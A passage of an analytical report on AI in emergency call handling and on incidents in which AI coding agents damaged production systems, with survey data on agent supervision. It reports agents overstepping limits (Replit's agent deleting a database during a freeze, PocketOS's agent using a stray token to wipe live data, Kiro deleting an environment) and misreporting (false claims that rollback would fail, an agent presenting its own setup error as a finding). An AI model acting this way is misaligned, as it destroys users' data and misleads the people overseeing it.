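Carbyne says the tool can handle six of every 20 calls about a crash and save up to 16 minutes of staff time, or about 2.7 minutes a call. At Carbyne's count of 39 calls a day, that would save about an hour and three-quarters, close to Fasold's estimate of at least two hours. Neither estimate is independent. Fasold also told Audacy that callers reach a human 90% of the time. With over a thousand emergency calls a day, that would mean the AI takes more than 100, well over twice Carbyne's count. Use may have grown, or one of the figures may be imprecise.

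The more important benefit is a shorter wait for people with other emergencies. Carbyne claims that distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", which is hard to interpret because it mixes a maximum with an average.

Even the start date is unclear. Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) planned to deploy the tool in the last quarter of 2023, and later reported that it began using it that autumn. But the journalist Colin Wood described the agency as still testing it in July 2024 (*New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI*, 2024). In an August 2026 statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold says the agency has used it "for the past two years". Autumn 2023 seems most likely, because the agency's plan and its fullest account agree. "Two years" may be a loose figure or may count from the end of a trial period.

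The statement responded to Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026), which presented the tool as new and far broader than it was. Tyler's corrected version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), describes the tool as limited mainly to car accidents. By then, national outlets had repeated the original, and worried residents were contacting the mayor's office and the city council, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The agency does not explicitly tell callers when they are speaking to an AI, so many residents probably first heard of the tool through a false headline.

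### Non-emergency lines in Lake County and elsewhere

Fasold told Axios that an AI error on a non-emergency line is an inconvenience, but on 911 "someone could die". Other centres seem to make the same distinction. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that an AI call-taker named AVA has handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months in Lake County, Indiana. Lake County Emergency Communications answers more than 670,000 telephone calls a year, so if AVA took six months to reach 35,000, it handled about a tenth of the county's calls in that time.

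Lake County does not appear to have published an error rate or a transfer rate, so it is unclear whether AVA resolved most of the calls it "handled" or passed many of them to staff. The difference between calls received and calls resolved can be large. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California, as saying that an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 without a call taker. The director called this a 30.31% improvement in efficiency, but the figure is only the share of calls that did not reach staff and does not measure whether the AI dealt with those callers correctly.

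Callers do not always choose the right number, so a non-emergency line needs a way to catch emergencies. Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls* says that the AI in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, transfers callers who use certain keywords to a 911 dispatcher. Callers can also ask for a person at any point. In Clark County, Washington, the AI passes on the information it has gathered so callers do not have to start again, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*.

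An overall error rate would be a poor measure of how well these transfers work. WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that this Wisconsin county took about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025. If 1% of such callers really had an emergency and the AI recognised 98% of those, it would miss 32 emergencies a year. One emergency caller in 50 would not get through to a dispatcher, but the missed emergencies would make up only 0.02% of all calls. Centres should therefore publish the share of emergencies that the AI misses.

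Stephen Wood doubts that AI would understand a caller who says a patient has "got the sugar", meaning diabetes, or a victim of domestic violence who pretends to order a pizza. Current language models can probably recognise both, whereas a keyword list would do so only if someone had added those phrases.

More centres are starting to use AI assistants anyway. The centre serving Salt Lake County, Utah, planned to put one on its non-emergency line on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

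### Seattle's nurse line and the warning of 2019

In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the Fire Department that using AI on medical 911 calls could lead to unequal treatment. The memo mentioned bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says these recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere".

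The department signed a data-sharing agreement that year with Corti, a Danish AI company. The department says it first used the AI only to check completed calls, then added live prompts in December 2023. Beekman (2026) explains in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the AI now listens to every medical 911 call. If it classes a call as minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas.

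The nurse line can offer a video consultation or a clinic instead of an ambulance. But if a caller still needs an ambulance, the usual limits on response times do not apply, and the city does not track the wait. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer and was later found dead. Her estate is suing. This happened before the live prompts began, but it shows how serious a wrong transfer could be.

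Transfers rose by 32% after the prompts began, less than the 50% that a Corti news release had claimed. The department's medical director had hoped dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not. The director still told a 2025 symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should extend it to more serious calls. That is a generous reading, since the prompts missed one of their main goals and the department has no figures to share on what happened to patients.

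More transfers could be good or bad, depending on who the extra callers were. Suppose the department used to transfer 100 callers a week, two of whom needed an ambulance quickly. It now transfers 132, and five of the extra 32 need an ambulance quickly. Auditors reviewing all the transfers would find about 95% suitable, even though nearly one in six of the extra ones was unsuitable.

The Fire Department told Beekman that it had taken a conservative approach, that dispatchers keep "the ultimate authority", and that it does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt. It also promised to be open about its use of AI from now on. These are reasonable points, but they do not address the 2019 warning, because a dispatcher who sees one call at a time cannot tell whether the AI flags callers with certain accents more often. To find out, someone would have to compare prompts and results across groups of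 callers.

City councillors questioned the department in September 2026. One of them, Rob Saka, said that people must stay involved from end to end, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that officials are considering whether to track ambulance waits. By November, outside experts wanted the city to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation. Tracking the waits would be useful whether or not the city suspends the AI, because callers whom dispatchers transfer without a prompt face the same delays.

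### Chicago's changeover to a new dispatch system

Chicago is replacing its conventional dispatch software, and its whole 911 operation will run on the new system. Far more depends on this system than on the AI tool in New Orleans, whose failure would leave a few dozen callers a day waiting for a person.

Chicago signed a $75 million contract with CentralSquare Technologies in 2019 and began phasing out its 30-year-old dispatch system in September 2026, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Set to Launch New Dispatch System* (2026). CBS News' *Chicago begins switch to new 911 dispatch system* (2026) reports that the first phase started on 22 September, although union leaders and city council members said the new system was not ready. WTTW News gives 7 December as the date for full deployment, while other reports give 2 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December, which is probably the same night.

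Veteran dispatchers say they never received the training and fixes the city promised after a delay in September, according to Focal News' *Chicago 911 Dispatchers Threaten No-Confidence Letters* (2026). Some were preparing letters saying they would not take the blame for failures. The city and CentralSquare reply that thousands of hours of training and round-the-clock support have prepared the staff.

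Focal News' *Chicago's New 911 Dispatch System Goes Live at 2 A.M. Tuesday* (2026) also describes a no-confidence petition with 213 signatures, which alleges dropped calls, wrong locations and incomplete building data. Focal News is a small outlet, and no established one appears to have confirmed the petition. The wider dispute over the system's readiness is better supported, because CBS News also reported it.

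A 90-minute telephone failure in late November added to the anger. Focal News' *Chicago 911 Phone Outage Leaves Hundreds of Calls Unanswered* (2026) reports that hundreds of calls may have gone unanswered, but the city says the failure was unrelated to the new system.

London's staff also doubted their system before the October 1992 cutover. But London allowed about five months between contract and launch, while Chicago has taken seven years and is introducing its system in phases. Staff object to some systems that go on to work, so their complaints are not enough to tell whether Chicago is ready.

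The city's reply does not settle the question either. If 500 people shared 5,000 hours of training, for example, each would have had ten hours, which might be plenty or far too little. It would be more useful to know how many dispatchers have passed a test on the version they will use, how the system performed under a full load of calls, and how quickly the control room could switch back to the old system.

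## Incident reports from AI agents in companies

Some companies have given AI agents much freer access to live systems than emergency centres have given them. When something goes wrong, the evidence usually comes from founders' posts, company statements and journalists' unnamed sources, and most of the people providing it have an interest in who is blamed.

Early reports can even be wrong about whether an agent was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted a finished series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame, no AI was involved, and a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but recutting it pushed the launch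 into 2027. A working backup would have made the deletion a minor problem, whether a person or an agent had caused it.

### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where people build programs by telling an AI agent what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, and returned to find that it had erased the database.

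When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all changes before making them (SFist (2025)). This reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. We don't know what the agent took to be true before the deletion.

The agent's next mistake is better documented. Fortune (2025) reports that it told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and posted that "the rollback did work", as LatestLY shows. Replit had already stated in its documentation, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

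Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database, and said this "should never be possible". Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software seems to have enforced it. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV.

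### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that some car rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes in detail how an AI agent deleted the company's production data on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company.

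1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.
2. It met a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway's servers.
3. To do so it needed a token, a credential that programs use in place of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
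5. The agent sent one deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.
6. The backups stored in the same volume disappeared from view too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, like the Replit agent's, may not give the real cause, although it fits what the agent did.

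The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the whole database, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But this did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning.

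Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the design made the most powerful kind the easiest to create. Narrower tokens probably did exist, but one for managing a live service's web addresses would presumably still need access to the live environment. It might not have prevented the deletion unless it also limited which commands the agent could send. The Daily WTF criticises PocketOS for keeping such a token in its code at all.

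Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, while deletions sent by programs took effect immediately. This made sense if a person had written and checked each program beforehand, but an agent can write a command and send it seconds later. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". For 13 hours, customers could not use a tool for tracking their cloud costs. Neither Amazon nor the employees have said publicly what information led the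 agent to this plan or who noticed the result.

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Kiro requests authorisation before it acts by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

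Amazon is right that access was a cause, because with narrower permissions the agent could not have deleted the environment. But an engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen a less drastic repair, so the agent's choice was probably a cause too. To call the AI's involvement a coincidence, as it did, Amazon would need evidence that people with that access make such mistakes about as often. It said only that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The London investigators called this kind of statement "negative assurance", and it is worth little unless Amazon has counted errors per change both with and without AI tools.

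The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Amazon told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are compatible if the earlier incident was purely internal, but Amazon has not described it.

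Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. Peer review makes sense under either explanation.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

An agent can also contribute to an outage without taking the harmful action itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out.

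Amazon says in a statement on these outages that only one involved AI. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the engineer was acting on the tool's advice. Someone reading the wiki directly might have noticed an old date or an unfamiliar procedure, clues that a summary can easily omit.

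It is less clear whether AI contributed to more of the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, a new use of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion may resemble the sanitising of New York's documents, but it could equally have been a correction. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

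### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was reducing calls. It expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls rose instead, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

The Finance Sector Union says in *WIN* that its members reported calls were rising while the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and told Information Age that it "should have been more thorough". The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave with a payment.

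The union called the bank's claim of fewer calls a lie, but both sides could have been partly right. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while other causes added 3,000, the bot would have worked as planned and staff would still have been busier. Nobody outside the bank can check whether this happened without the weekly figures, which the union says the bank refused to share.

Even if calls had fallen by 2,000 a week as expected, it seems doubtful that this would have replaced the work of 45 people. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes per call. If a call takes ten minutes, the bot would have saved about 333 hours, or the work of nine people. The gap between nine and 45 is large, though staff also have breaks and other duties, and the bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

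No account describes a mistake by the bot. It is unclear whether the bot did enough on its own to count as an AI agent. The case is useful mainly as an example of a company planning its staffing around what it expected an AI system to do.

### Agent errors and decisions about access

Most of these incidents required both a mistake by the agent and a decision to let it act, but people arguing over whether "the AI" caused an incident tend to treat the two as competing explanations.

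| Incident | What the agent got wrong | What people decided or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | It deleted data during a freeze and gave a false answer about recovery | Replit let an agent in development reach the production database |
| PocketOS | It deleted a volume without being asked and without checking what was on it | PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file, and Railway allowed deletion by a single command |
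| Amazon's Kiro | It chose to delete and recreate a live environment, by employees' account | The engineer had excessive permissions and needed no second approval |
| Amazon's shopping site | It gave inaccurate advice based on an old wiki | The engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the error spread |
| Commonwealth Bank | Nothing documented | Managers cut jobs on the strength of a forecast |

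The causes in the right-hand column are usually easier to fix. Replit could not guarantee that its agent would obey every future freeze, but it could block the agent's access to the production database. PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent, and Crane says they gave no protection because nothing forced the model to follow them, whereas a limit in the hosting company's software would have applied whatever the model did.

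The agent's errors still matter. An agent that asks before deleting anything is safer under any set of permissions, and nobody can foresee every access token left in an old file.

### How the incidents compare with London's failure

The 1992 London failure combined a false assumption about the conditions the system would operate in, a forced timetable, staff warnings that managers did not act on, and an untested fallback. In the table below, "unknown" means the public record does not settle the matter.

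| Incident | False domain assumption | Forced timetable | Staff warnings not acted on | Untested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Present: a typed instruction would stop the agent | Absent: Lemkin was running his own experiment | Unknown | Present: Lemkin did not know the rollback worked until he tried it |
| PocketOS | Present: the token could manage only web addresses | Unknown | Unknown | Present: the newest backup Crane could use was three months old |
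| Amazon's Kiro | Present: the engineer's permissions were narrower than they really were | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon's shopping site | Present: the wiki was up to date | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Commonwealth Bank | Present: calls would fall | Unknown | Present, until the bank reversed the cuts | Absent: the staff were still there |

Every case in the table has an entry for false assumptions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because after almost any accident someone can name a belief that turned out to be wrong. A more useful question is how hard each belief would have been to check beforehand. London's ambulance service needed to know the location and status of about 300 moving ambulances, all day. PocketOS needed to find out what one token could do, and the bank needed to look at its own call figures. The assumptions in the agent cases were much easier to check,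 so they are easier to correct, but the failure to check them is also harder to excuse.

The many unknowns in the other columns partly reflect the sources. The London investigators could read minutes and interview managers, while a company that posts a statement after an outage has little reason to discuss its deadlines. Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked it closely. This put pressure on developers to adopt a tool, but it did not set a date for a particular system to go live. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but only afterwards, so the remark does not show that anyone had warned managers in advance.

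The Commonwealth Bank case is the closest to the London ambulance case on staff warnings, because in both the people answering the phones had better information than the managers planning the change. London's union representatives could not get a meeting with the board. The bank's staff had a union that could take the dispute to an outside body, and the bank backed down before the jobs had gone.

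### Gradual entry, inspection and undoing

There are good reasons to doubt that London's dispatch failure is much of a guide to AI agents. The ambulance service changed its entire control room in one morning, whereas companies can introduce agents gradually, perhaps starting with tasks in which the agent only reads files or asks before each step. An agent can often check the live system before acting, while London's software could use only the records it received. Agents' mistakes can also be reversible, unlike an ambulance's delay. Programmers undo changes to code every day, and Replit's user and PocketOS both recovered their data.

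However, an agent's access can increase suddenly even when a company adopts it gradually. London's managers took a bad risk with their cutover, but they knew which morning it would happen. PocketOS had no equivalent, because nobody there decided to let the agent delete live data. The agent gained that ability when it found the token.

Being able to inspect a system helps only if the agent does so and the records are accurate. The PocketOS agent could have looked up where the volume was in use before deleting it, but by its own account it did not. Amazon's wiki was available but out of date.

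A missing record also contributed to a deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs courses for people who work with data. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an incident report in early March 2026. Quali's *The $5 Decision That Wiped 2.5 Years of Production Data* (2026) says he was moving another website to AWS with help from Claude. Claude was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment and keeps a "state file" recording what it manages. The state file was missing, and Grigorev had put the new site on the same setup as existing systems to save a few dollars a month. The session ended with the loss of two and a half years of course data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that the agent deleted backups too, and points to the lack of manual review and backup checks. Quali's account, published on its company blog, argues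 for more governance of agents, but it also describes the incident as ordinary, which seems fair. Of all these cases, this one most resembles London's missing status reports, because the software relied on an incomplete record.

Whether work can be undone depends heavily on permissions and system design. For example, suppose an agent on Railway, which has a 48-hour delay, wrongly deletes something ten times a year, and the data's owner notices nine of these deletions within 48 hours. With the delay, the owner permanently loses data once a year instead of ten times, although the agent is no more accurate. The delay does much less for an archive that people open only once a year.

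Recovering the data also does not undo everything that happened in the meantime. PocketOS's customers had to deal with people waiting for cars on Saturday morning, before the bookings were restored.

### Many companies with the same fault

London's dispatch software served one city, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so a fault in the model could cause trouble for all of them at once.

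If 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance on any day that their agent deletes something important, and the errors are independent, about one company a day will need help. Ten or more will need it on the same day only about once in nine million days. If all the errors instead come from one shared fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and affects every company, the average number of deletions is the same, but all 1,000 companies will ask for help on the same day. Crane waited more than 30 hours for a definite answer from Railway even without that many companies asking for help at once.

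None of the incidents here shows a model failing at many companies at once, so such a failure remains a prediction. Claude was involved at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but it is a popular model, and the two cases happened weeks apart with different causes, so they are not evidence of a common fault. The clearest shared weakness was in Railway's software, which gave customers no way to undo a deletion command sent by their programs. Switching to a different AI model would not have fixed that problem.

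## Surveys and usage data on AI agents at work

Incident reports cannot show how often AI agents fail. Surveys and usage records can help because they also cover ordinary work, but most measure how closely people supervise agents or how often agents succeed, not how often agents do harm.

### How companies limit and check their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 agents that were in production or a pilot.

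Of the 60 of these agents with data on the number of steps they took before a person stepped in, 68% took fewer than ten and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 31 with data on how builders checked the output, 74% had output checked by people, 52% by a language model acting as a judge, and 42% by fixed rules. Many builders used more than one method.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the main steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot choose a different goal. Another team let its agent read the live system and report faults, but not change anything.

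This limit on steps is much more cautious than the arrangements at Replit or PocketOS. But it does not limit the damage a single step can do, and PocketOS lost its live database to one command.

The percentages are also rough. Even if the samples had been random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% and 15 for the 74%. They were not, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through events linked to Berkeley and professional networks. The study also left out agents that companies had abandoned. If those agents had equally tight limits, the limits do not explain why the others survived.

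Testing was less thorough than supervision. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and only 39% of surveyed builders compared their agent with existing software or human workers. Some errors also appear long after the agent has finished. The insurance team, for example, got its feedback from financial losses and delayed approvals.

### How supervision changes with experience

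Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on usage records rather than survey answers. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. Users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

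Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but users with 750 sessions are unusual. The auto-approval analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case experience did not cause the whole increase.

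More interruptions also don't necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Interrupting an agent works best when a mistake unfolds slowly. The longest 0.1% of agent turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which gives an attentive user time to notice a mistake. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Requiring a person's approval beforehand could have stopped it, if that person read the request and did not accept it out of automation bias.

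Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls made by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

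These figures are reassuring but uncertain. Claude itself classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Whether an action is irreversible can depend on systems that Claude cannot see, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas even very long agent turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because one measures human effort and the other measures the agent's running time. METR's estimate is good evidence of capability, but because it is for a 50% success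 rate, it is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on a live system.

### How much work people hand over

Agents now do too much work for people to watch all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Watching all of this work live would take about three full-time observers for each researcher.

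The figures best known outside OpenAI are about Codex, its coding agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual users in one sample had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. The share of requests that long could be much smaller. If only one request in 100 was, a user who made 30 requests would have a 26% chance of making at least one. A model estimated the hours, and the sample included only users who had let OpenAI train on their requests. The figures do not show how often the agent succeeded.

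Anthropic has since published another study of Claude Code, covering about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports average use of 20 hours a week. But the sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is not well suited to tracking how one person's supervision changes over time.

### Success by kind of task

A second OpenAI report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and examined where its coding agents do well and badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

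| Research task | Period in 2026 | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to October | 25% |

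The gap between the last two rows is wider than the improvement in either time band, so knowing what kind of task an agent has may be more useful than knowing how long the task would take a person.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. For example, if they assigned only the two kinds of work in the last two rows, raising monitoring from 10% to half of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 52%, even if the agents got no better at either kind. Agents have almost certainly improved since March, but the table cannot show by how much.

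In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left the uncertain ones out of its success rate. If the classifier counted 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 uncertain cases, for example, the reported success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%.

An agent that doesn't finish a task alone has not necessarily failed or done harm. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. An agent that stops to ask before deleting a database makes the right choice but lowers the rate of unaided success. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but admits that the tool may not be asking at the right moments.

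Tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoid some of these problems because Epoch chose the tasks and its staff know what good work looks like. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

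GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a warning for companies that use a language model to judge work, especially its own.

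Progress has been much faster on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index has 240 projects, so the number of acceptable results rose from six to about 99.

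The two results are compatible because a freelance project usually comes with its own brief and files, while an Epoch employee has to know how the organisation works and what it considers a good chart. Dispatchers have similar knowledge that is missing from their records. About 141 of the freelance projects still fell below the professional standard, and a client would have to check the work to know which ones.

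### What uneven reliability means for rollout

A company that introduces an agent in stages might reasonably start with the work the agent does best, but good results there are weak evidence of how it will do at the next stage. If OpenAI had tried its agents only on monitoring, it could have expected them to succeed about four times in five, then found that they succeeded only one time in four when writing code to serve models. London's ambulance service made a similar mistake when it first tried status reports with the crews it thought most supportive.

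An agent can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when Hong and colleagues asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, the result was cluttered. A manager who approved the agent for "making charts" would have approved it for both tasks, including the one it did badly.

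A short trial can detect a large difference in success rates. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time has about an 86% chance of completing at least seven of ten trial tasks, while one that succeeds 25% of the time has less than a 1% chance. Ten tasks of each new kind would usually have been enough to distinguish the two jobs at OpenAI, but far too few to reveal a rare but disastrous error.

Companies also need to be careful when they change models. Pan and colleagues found that teams adjust their instructions, tests and surrounding software to the habits of one model, and that switching to a newer model can break the system they built. One team had to keep an older model running alongside its replacement. A new model may be better overall but still fail at a step where the old one happened to work.

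General rankings do little to predict this. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the difference on Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, the same as GPT-6 Astra had in October, while Fable rose from 65% to 82% with an update. The tasks may have differed between rounds, but a company that expected every new version to do its work better could have been disappointed.

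### Why there is no general failure rate

None of these sources gives the number that incident reports lack, which is how many harmful failures agents cause per task. They do not even count the same things:

| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Agents that companies have in use |
| Anthropic | Sessions, turns and single actions |
| Axios, on Codex | Users who made at least one request of a given length |
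| OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed |
| Hong and colleagues | Requirements met within each task |

The same agent can look safe or dangerous depending on whether harm is measured per action, per task or per week. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1% of its actions, takes 50 actions per task and does 20 tasks a week. If the harmful actions occur independently, it does harm in about 5% of tasks and 63% of weeks.

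Public information about agents is also patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products, with separate categories for evaluation and safety. It notes that even basic questions, such as who develops the most influential agents and where organisations use them, have no clear answers. The index replaces a 2024 edition but uses substantially different criteria, so a change between the two would not necessarily mean that developers became more or less open. Such an index can record what companies disclose about safety tests, but a missing result could mean either that a company did no test or that it kept the result private.

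Incident counts alone don't show how often agents fail. EconoTimes reports that California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Eighty escapes in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, while 80 in 100 million would suggest that escapes are rare, though each could still be serious. Calculating a rate would require OpenAI to publish the number of test runs over the same period and explain what it counts as an escape.

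## Safeguards the inquiries recommended and their counterparts for AI agents

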